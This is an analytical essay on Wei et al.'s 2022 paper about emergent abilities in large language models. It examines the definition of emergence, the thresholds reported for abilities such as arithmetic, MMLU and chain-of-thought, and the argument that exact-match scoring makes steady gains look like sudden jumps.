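# Wei et al. (2022), "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", and its definition of emergence

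## What does the paper mean by an emergent ability?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2022, surveys earlier results and identifies tasks on which small language models failed and large ones succeeded.

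### Scale, loss and scaling curves

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, which may be a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Wei and colleagues use parameter count and training compute to measure a model's scale.

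Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word, averaged over the text.

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right word a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and a model that gives it one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. A lower loss is better, and even a slight gain in the right word's probability lowers it.

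Loss falls very regularly with scale. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe the relation as a power law, roughly $L = aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is compute and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The relation is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes and holds over several orders of magnitude. Similar lines hold for the number of parameters and the amount of training data, provided that none of the three runs short; Ganguli and colleagues compare them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. It lets a developer train a few models with little compute and estimate the loss of one that needs much more.

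A scaling curve is any plot of performance against scale, with one point for each model. Performance is often accuracy on a test, so the score expected from random guessing matters (25% on a multiple-choice test with four options). Most tasks in the survey use few-shot prompting, in which the model gets a few worked examples in its input, followed by a new case, with no further training.

### From physics to language models

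The idea behind the definition comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could start from those laws and rebuild the world, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One of his examples is a series of molecules of growing size. Ammonia, a pyramid of four atoms, turns inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had measured any flipping in the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips at all. The sugar molecule has a fixed handedness, which ammonia lacks, but it's hard to say at which step in the series this property appeared.

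Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), a post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, he defined emergence as qualitative changes in behaviour that "arise from varying a quantitative parameter". He used nearly the same wording in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). Wei and colleagues adopted this general notion and narrowed it to language models.

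Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from more scale, and "phase transition" only where the change is sharp. Uranium changes sharply, starting a chain reaction above a critical mass, while the specialisation of labour develops more gradually. Steinhardt counted both as emergence. Wei and colleagues also call the qualitative change they describe a phase transition, which makes the two ideas hard to distinguish.

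Ganguli and colleagues contributed the idea of unpredictability. They argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities. In their best-known example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version gets 8%, and the 175-billion version gets 80%. They considered such jumps compatible with smooth scaling laws because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output. It can change fast while the whole changes slowly, much as the weather on a given day is harder to forecast than the seasonal average. They also wrote that it is not clear when or why the jumps happen.

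### Three claims in one definition

With this background, the one-line definition can be pulled apart into three claims, which readers often run together.

- **Presence.** Large models have an ability that small ones lack. Two models are enough to check this.
- **Sharpness.** The ability appears abruptly as scale grows. To check this one needs the models in between, and some standard for what counts as abrupt.
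- **Unpredictability.** Small models do not let one forecast the ability. This depends on the forecaster's method and on what the forecaster gets to look at.

None of these properties guarantees the others. Ice melts sharply, but anyone who knows the melting point can predict when. In Anderson's series of molecules, handedness is present at one end and absent at the other, with no obvious jump in between.

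The definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues add sharpness when they describe the scaling curve of an emergent ability, in which performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random. They present unpredictability as a consequence of the definition, which the abstract follows with "Thus, emergent abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models."

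How good is that inference? It works in one case. If every small model scores at chance, the line through their scores is flat, and extending a flat line forecasts chance for ever. But presence alone doesn't ensure a flat line, since "not present" could also cover a score that is low and creeping upward. And a forecaster need not stop at that one line. The same small models also have a loss, and perhaps scores on easier versions of the task, and these may be improving while accuracy stands still. Whether such signals are good enough to forecast with is a question for experiments, and a definition can't settle it. (The word "simply" in the abstract arguably concedes some of this.)

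The argument is better in another abstract for the same paper, on Google's research site, which lists the paper as Zoph, Raffel and colleagues (2022), *Emergent abilities of large language models*. It describes emergent abilities as having "close to random performance until evaluated on a model of sufficiently large scale", and the abstract's conclusion is that a scaling law from small models will not predict them. This follows because the premise includes the near-random performance of smaller models.

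Wei et al. seem all along to have meant more by emergence than an ability being absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In the paper's public review discussion, which Havlík (2025) quotes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, they gave examples of abilities that are not emergent, and the first was abilities that "arise smoothly as a result of model scale". An ability that arises smoothly can easily be absent in the smallest models and present in the largest, so it should count as emergent under the one-line definition.

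Later authors took different definitions of emergence from the paper. Rogers and Luccioni, in the position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), found at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Two of these are properties that nobody explicitly trained for and, nearly the reverse, properties that a model learned from its training data. The other two are Wei and colleagues' presence definition and a stronger version that adds sharpness and unpredictability. The stronger version seems to have become the usual one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), report that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities.

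### Techniques, and thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues define emergence separately for techniques, which are ways of prompting or further training a model. They call a technique emergent if it gives no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The usual example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It makes small models perform worse but large ones perform much better.

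To decide whether a technique is emergent, the paper compares a model using it with the same model on the same task without it, rather than with chance. A technique can therefore be emergent on a task that small models already perform fairly well, as long as its benefit appears only with scale. This extension is reasonable, but it means that a list of "emergent abilities" under the paper's rules includes both tasks that models perform above chance only at scale and techniques that start to help only at scale.

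Wei and colleagues also caution that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, a caveat that much of the later discussion overlooked. Better data, a different architecture or an improved training procedure may bring the ability to smaller models. They give cases where this had already happened. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. These cases are a problem for the definition if it is read literally, because the smaller model has the ability and the larger one lacks it. Rogers and Luccioni call the presence definition questionable for this sort of reason. The natural fix is to apply "smaller" and "larger" only within a family of models that share a training recipe, so that a threshold depends on both the ability and the recipe.

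### How small is "smaller"?

A more basic worry about defining emergence by presence is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. A model with one or two parameters can't do anything, so nearly everything GPT-3 does is emergent compared with it, and the word no longer distinguishes some abilities from others.

In the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei grants that most tasks meet the definition "in an uninteresting way" if the smallest models considered are small enough. Wei relays a suggestion from the computational linguist Tal Linzen to set a minimum model size for the comparison, and calls it potentially good, but adds that few people are really making this quibble. Linzen's fix would work, but someone would have to choose and justify the minimum, and a different minimum would give a different list of emergent abilities.

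Wei gives a fuller answer to a related objection, that performance would improve smoothly if we could train models of every size. Surely a model with 1,000,000 parameters would not score 50% while one with 1,000,001 scored 90%. Wei replies that nobody has models at such fine steps. Even if they did, Wei argues, performance would be flat below some size and rise above it, and nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. For Wei, the important contrast is between behaviours that developers can predict from models with a thousandth of the compute, such as GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, and behaviours that they can't predict even from models with half the compute.

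I find it hard to read this as a defence of the one-line definition.

It no longer treats presence as the interesting part and relies instead on the flat stretch and the failed forecast. That may well be the right choice, but both claims then need evidence of their own. Rogers and Luccioni doubt the evidence for sharpness because common model sizes are 13, 70 and 150-plus billion parameters, which gives too few points to tell a jump from a slope. They also think Wei's contrast is unfair, because GPT-4's developers knew their target evaluation in advance and optimised for predictable scaling, while the hard-to-predict tasks came from a benchmark for which nobody had planned in that way.

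### Does a jump in scores amount to emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science, have a different objection. They argue that emergence requires a new and simpler description of a system, one that predicts its behaviour without the microscopic detail. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which describes water through bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass and ignores the position of each molecule. This definition doesn't require an abrupt change. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if success at a task came with new "coarse-grained" representations inside the network, meaning internal variables that summarise many details and help produce the answer.

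By this standard, a jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds its last loop and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues deny that this sudden improvement is emergence. They also discuss OthelloGPT, a network that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal picture of the board. They treat it as a possible case of emergence even though it involved no increase in scale, with caveats about how compact that picture is.

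*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, gives more support to a definition that does not require sharpness. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty and holds that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for it. But McKenzie calls a property novel when a whole has it and its parts do not, as water is wet and a single molecule is not. A small language model is not a part of a large one, so Wei and colleagues compare two wholes of different sizes. Their comparison is closer to Anderson's series of molecules than to McKenzie's definition.

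Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls the definition "too phenomenological" because it relies on the shape of a graph and leaves out the internal mechanisms. In Havlík's thought experiment, people have only ever built large models. Without small-model failures for comparison, they could not call any ability emergent in the paper's sense, yet the abilities and their causes would be the same. Havlík and Krakauer's group agree that one has to look inside the network, but Havlík concludes that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent, while Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete.

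The paper's purpose was narrower than either critique assumes, which answers much of both. Wei and colleagues wanted to know where results from small models stop being a guide to large ones. A test that needs only published scores is useful for that, and a definition based on internal variables would have left them almost nothing to survey in 2022. Havlík's imagined world is also a somewhat weaker objection, because people with no small models would not ask what small models had failed to reveal. But the narrow purpose doesn't justify using physics to suggest an explanation. Calling a rise in accuracy a phase transition suggests that something inside the network has reorganised, and a scaling curve is no evidence of that. Wei and colleagues list how and why emergent abilities occur as an open question.

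### What changed between the two versions

Wei et al. also softened one conclusion when they revised the paper. In the first version, they wrote that further scaling "will likely" give larger models new emergent abilities, and in its abstract that emergence "implies" more scaling could extend what models can do. In the revised version and the TMLR abstract, they wrote only that emergence "raises the question of whether additional scaling could potentially" do so.

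The argument supports only the weaker wording. Some abilities emerged at past scales, but the definition gives no reason to expect more at the next scale up. One might still expect more by induction from past cases, as Wei evidently did. Wei's 2023 post lists, among the reasons emergence is notable, that further scaling "can be expected to elicit more emergent abilities".

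## Which abilities did it report, and at what scale did they appear?

Wei and colleagues' main list of emergent abilities has 23 entries. Ten are tasks, or groups of tasks, that models attempt with few-shot prompting, and 13 are techniques. The smallest model at which an entry emerged has 40 million parameters, and the largest has 540 billion. The training compute at which they emerged ranges from $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, a factor of about 28,000. Most of the results come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

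### The two test collections

Most of the tasks come from two collections. One is BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Its tasks include guessing a film from emoji, sorting words, unscrambling letters and finding checkmate in one move. Human experts checked the tasks and provided a baseline score.

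The other collection, MMLU, is closer to a school exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the authors estimate that experts would score about 90%.

### Arithmetic, and how to estimate compute

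*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported the model's jump in three-digit addition. Brown and colleagues gave models of eight sizes 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exactly correct answers. The largest model got 94.2% of three-digit subtraction problems right, an even higher score than it got for three-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than one in ten three-digit problems right in either operation, but about half of the two-digit ones.

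Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters all the same. Their threshold therefore marks the first visible success and is a long way from mastery. For four- and five-digit problems they put it at 175 billion, where accuracy was about 25% and 10%. In a blog post about the paper, Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describe multi-digit addition as approximately random all the way from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, with the jump coming after that. One can read the same points either way. (The next section takes up whether the all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump.)

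The large model probably didn't succeed by memorising answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

The compute figure for the 13-billion model is $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Such figures come from a standard approximation, which also appears in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

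$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The 13-billion GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}.$$

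The formula also shows an error in the paper's table of models, which lists Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model at $2.65 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, less than the 12-billion-parameter model above it. With 850 billion tokens, the formula gives ten times as much, $2.65 \times 10^{23}$, and the paper's list of thresholds has this correct figure.

### Exams, truthfulness and word meanings

On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would score. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%. Gopher and Chinchilla were also near chance at 7 billion parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues report 67.6% for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and 60% for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla's score was higher than the 63.4%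 that expert forecasters had expected by June 2023, more than a year after the paper came out.

These thresholds differ by a factor of four in parameters but are much closer in compute, at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, because Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text as Gopher. Wei and colleagues call the result striking because it could mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires this much scale, at least for models without external memory.

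That reading looks too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a model finetuned on other question-answering datasets, which scored 48.9% on MMLU with only 11 billion parameters. And some of what appeared between 7 and 70 billion parameters was the ability to take a multiple-choice test. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU when the scoring used the text of each answer instead of its letter. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on a made-up test that required no knowledge, just picking the letter beside a given word.

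TruthfulQA is a less certain example. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, introduced a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, written to make GPT-3 fail. Larger models at first did worse on it. Wei and colleagues report that Gopher stayed at chance until 280 billion parameters, where it scored more than 20 points above chance. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper by Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues that introduced Gopher, reports that accuracy improved consistently with scale in every variant of the set-up they compared. Wei and colleagues themselves classify the TruthfulQA task in BIG-Bench as one where performance is above chance and unrelated to scale.

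In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so chance is 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% at full size, and Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without much success. The largest Chinchilla model also failed to beat chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the problem was GPT-3's design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that uses context on both sides. PaLM has the same left-to-right design, but it beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

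Wei and colleagues use this case to warn against treating a flat curve as permanent, and it supports that warning. But it doesn't show that the task needs $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, because BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model that does use context on both sides, scored 69.6% after finetuning on the task. Like the MMLU threshold, this threshold applies to prompting a general model.

### Techniques that help only large models

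Four of the 13 techniques show how widely the thresholds vary. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Writing out the steps cut the accuracy of LaMDA with 8 billion parameters from 3.2% to 1.6%. It raised accuracy from 5.7% to 8.2% at 68 billion parameters, and from 6.5% to 14.3% at 137 billion. The list gives the threshold as 68 billion, where the model still gets more than nine in ten problems wrong. The well-known gain, from 17.9% to 56.9%, came with PaLM 540B.

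The threshold also depends on the problems. On MultiArith, an easier set, the technique already raised PaLM 8B's score from 4.2% to 15.8%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, it lowered LaMDA's score even at 137 billion parameters. To see which errors a larger model fixes, the same researchers read 45 of PaLM 62B's errors and found 20 misunderstandings of the question, 18 missing steps and 7 other mistakes. PaLM 540B corrected many in each group. The researchers concluded that success probably requires several abilities at once, including arithmetic and staying on topic.

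Instruction finetuning means further training a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow new ones. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), by Wei, Bosma and colleagues, reports tests of the technique at 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On kinds of task left out of that training, it hurt the three smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Wei, Bosma and colleagues guess that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up all the capacity of the small models.

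Scratchpads work at a much smaller scale. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues finetuned models on 100,000 addition problems with up to eight digits, with the steps of long addition written out. Models above a certain size, which Wei and colleagues put at about 40 million parameters, could solve such problems. Models trained on the answers alone failed even at 1 billion parameters, the largest size in the experiment.

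The last of the four is a way for a model to assess its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Wei and colleagues report that this beat the more standard method, which uses the probabilities of the answer options, only at 52 billion parameters. Calibration itself, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved with model size more generally.

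### A threshold is a gap between two models

Researchers trained models at only certain sizes, so each threshold is the size of the first model that succeeded. The true point of change, if there is one, lies between that model and the next smaller one. The last column below gives the ratio of the two models' training compute, calculated from the paper's table of models.

| Ability | First success | Training FLOPs | Next smaller model | Compute ratio |
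|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B | 2 |
| MMLU average | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 14 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7B | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B | 9 |
| Chain-of-thought, math problems | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8B | 18 |
| Instruction finetuning | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8B | 18 |
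| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | LaMDA 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 17M | 3 |
| Self-assessed calibration | Anthropic 52B | 2.6 × 10²³ | 12B | 4 |

The Gopher and Chinchilla results are good evidence that the larger models had the abilities, but poor evidence that the abilities appeared suddenly, because the gaps between model sizes are too wide to distinguish a jump from a steady climb. The Chinchilla comparison is also harder to interpret because the larger model had nearly seven times the training text as well as ten times the parameters. Three-digit arithmetic has the narrowest gap in the table, but the first success was a score below 10%, and the large rise came in the next gap, from 13 to 175 billion parameters.

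### How common is emergence?

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to find out which kinds of task emerge. They acknowledged that the definition of near-random performance is partly subjective, so two co-authors worked together and agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

Wei's 2024 slides, *Intuitions on language models*, classify 202 BIG-Bench tasks as 33% emergent, 29% smoothly improving, 22% flat, 13% uncorrelated with scale and 2.5% getting worse. Without the eight tasks that fit none of these groups, the 2022 labels give the same percentages (67, 58, 45, 27 and 5 tasks). The percentages therefore come from the same hand sort and add no new evidence.

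The share of tasks that count as emergent depends heavily on which models exist. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and the other 42 emerged only with PaLM. Without PaLM, 12% of all tasks would have counted as emergent and 43% as flat.

Wei et al. found no clear trend in which types of task are emergent. Analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest proportions of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low proportions, which surprised them because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence. The arithmetic tasks fell into different categories. Five versions of "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent, "multistep arithmetic" stayed flat, and a task called just "arithmetic" was put in a leftover category because it emerged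 at 1 billion parameters.

Gopher's results, which Rae and colleagues published task by task, suggest that some labels would change with another family of models. A quiz about Hindu mythology and culture is emergent in the hand sort, but Gopher's scores on it rose with each increase in size across six models: 18.8%, 23.6%, 27.9%, 30.3%, 37.0% and 80.0%. A task about human organs and senses is smooth in the hand sort, but the smallest and second-largest Gopher models both scored 42.4%, and the largest scored 84.8%. One reason is that some tests are small. Every Gopher score on a reading-comprehension task from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, is a multiple of 1/22, so there were perhaps 22 questions. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 50% on it, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 27%.

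### What the list of 137 counts

In the blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei collects the known examples to show that emergence is not rare. They are 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 other tasks and 12 techniques.

The number is a correct count of entries, but not all of the entries are independent discoveries. Each MMLU subject is a separate entry, and 44 of the 51 come from one comparison, between Chinchilla 7B and Chinchilla 70B. If a general skill at multiple-choice questions appeared between those two models, it would produce many of the 44 at once. Arithmetic also appears more than once, as three-digit sums, as four- and five-digit sums, and as a BIG-Bench task that again includes three-digit sums. Listing the MMLU subjects separately does show differences that the average hides, since Wei lists 7 of them, including anatomy and high-school psychology,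 as emerging already at 7 billion parameters.

### Thresholds that moved

The paper's best evidence that thresholds are not fixed is that PaLM 62B scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 175B scored near chance. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, guessing films from emoji and answering questions in Persian. The two models used nearly equal training compute, $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs for PaLM and $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3, because PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion. LaMDA 137B is a better comparison because it used almost twice PaLM 62B's compute and also scored near chance on these tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from its way of splitting numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, since that would have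 required training many large models.

Within months, smaller models could also follow instructions. Wei and colleagues cite work by Sanh and others that induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. They also cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, whose 1.3-billion-parameter version outperformed much larger models in human ratings. Human ratings don't measure accuracy on unseen tasks, so the 68-billion and 1.3-billion figures are not strictly comparable. *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (2024) later reported an average gain of 30.3 points on F1, a measure of answer accuracy, for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. However, its training aimed to produce specialised models, which is easier than producing a model that can follow any instruction.

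By 2025, open models with under 10 billion parameters could do simple arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), LLaMA 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B all scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction without instruction finetuning. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) reports that an unmodified open model, apparently an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 76.5% on grade-school math in English. PaLM 540B had reached 56.9% only with chain-of-thought prompting. The original BIG-Bench tasks had also become too easy for the best models, so researchers built a harder successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025).

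These models are small in parameters but not in training compute. Developers now train them on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the same training compute, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LLaMA 3 8B trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, when the optimum by that measure is about 20. That comes to around 15 trillion tokens and, by the same formula as before, $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. This is more than twice the compute of GPT-3 175B and about 30 times that of GPT-3 13B, so LLaMA 3's success at arithmetic shows a large fall in the parameters required but no fall in compute.

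## Are the jumps an effect of scoring, and how has Wei replied?

Wei and colleagues raised the scoring problem themselves. Exact match gives credit only for a fully correct answer, so a model could get closer to the right answers for a long time before its score rose. To check for this, they took six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump and plotted the loss on each task next to the usual score. If the loss fell where the score was flat, the small models were improving in a way the score didn't capture.

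The loss fell on all six tasks, even among models that scored near chance. This agreed with an earlier finding in the BIG-Bench paper that the log-probability of the right answer improves smoothly with scale.

The loss curves weren't entirely smooth, though. On the three tasks where the model has to write out an answer (modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), the loss curve had an "elbow" at the same scale where the error rate began to drop. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain that elbow, because loss falls with every small gain.

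Wei and colleagues also rescored three written-answer tasks with every metric in BIG-Bench, including several that give partial credit, and the jump appeared under all of them. They concluded that the lack of partial credit is "at best an incomplete explanation", and added that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

The partial-credit check is weaker than it looks because of two of its metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text. In an appendix to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that scores on both metrics can also change sharply. BLEU can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero, because the answer contains no four-word sequence to match. In simulations, ROUGE fell sharply when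 the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo start from the smooth scaling laws for loss. As the loss per token $L$ falls, the probability given to the right token, $p = e^{-L}$, climbs gradually towards 1. Now take a task whose answer has $k$ tokens. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, then

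$$\text{exact match} = p^{k}, \qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens} = k(1-p).$$

For an answer of five digits, with one token per digit, this gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Loss per digit | Exact match | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

When per-digit accuracy on a five-digit answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model gets 1.5 fewer digits wrong on average, and its exact-match score rises by about 3 points. The same improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 30 points, so the larger jump comes from the scoring, not from a sudden change in the model.

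Small test sets and a shortage of large models also make the curve look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.03% will nearly always score zero on a 100-question test, so small models look completely incapable. If researchers have trained few large models, the steep part of the curve is just a line between two distant points.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. Digits in a sum depend on one another through carrying, and missed carries were a common error in GPT-3. If the five digits were always all right or all wrong, exact-match accuracy would equal $p$, and the scoring would add no steepness. Real answers probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

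If the formula held, the jumps would also be predictable, because exact match would equal $e^{-kL}$ and could be calculated from a forecast of the loss $L$.

### Three tests

The first test used GPT-3 and its InstructGPT variants, because outsiders could query them. The sizes available in March 2023 were 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested them on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy jumped with model size on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer, and performance improved steadily with size instead. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly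 geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^k$ implies.

This is good evidence that scoring matters greatly in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth, since the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26 and a curve through four points could miss abrupt changes. They also checked the shape of the curve after the fact and did not use the three smaller models to forecast the largest one's score.

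For the second test, they surveyed BIG-Bench. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step from one model to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Wei's hand-labelled list showed emergence on 4 metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because if most tasks do, most emergent tasks will too.

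They also warned that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some jumps would turn up by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families multiply to 88,000. Finally, they rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right one.

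In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody was known to have reported any. Small networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly in average error as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt to within a fixed error, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. Transformers classifying handwritten characters and convolutional networks classifying handwritten digits also seemed to jump when they got credit only for labelling a whole set correctly. Harsh scoring alone can therefore create a jump, but this test doesn't show whether it created any particular jump in a language model.

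Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim less than their title suggests. They say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Why multiple-choice tests need their own account

The $p^k$ argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model picks one option. Accuracy there depends on whether the model gives the right option more probability than each wrong one.

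Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation of scores step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they began with the log-probability of the right answer out of everything the model might write. This correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. When they used the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options instead, the percentage of questions with such a strong correlation fell to 40%. Converting to accuracy lowered it further.

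To forecast accuracy, one has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30, but also raises that of a wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did, yet it picks the wrong one.

The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, which qualifies the 2023 result. A smooth curve under the Brier score may still be hard to predict, and it may not reflect progress on the task. On a two-option test, a model that always puts 99% on one option but is right only half the time has an average loss of 2.31 and a Brier score of 0.49. A model that puts 50% on every option does much better on both measures, with a loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25, although it is no better at identifying the right answers.

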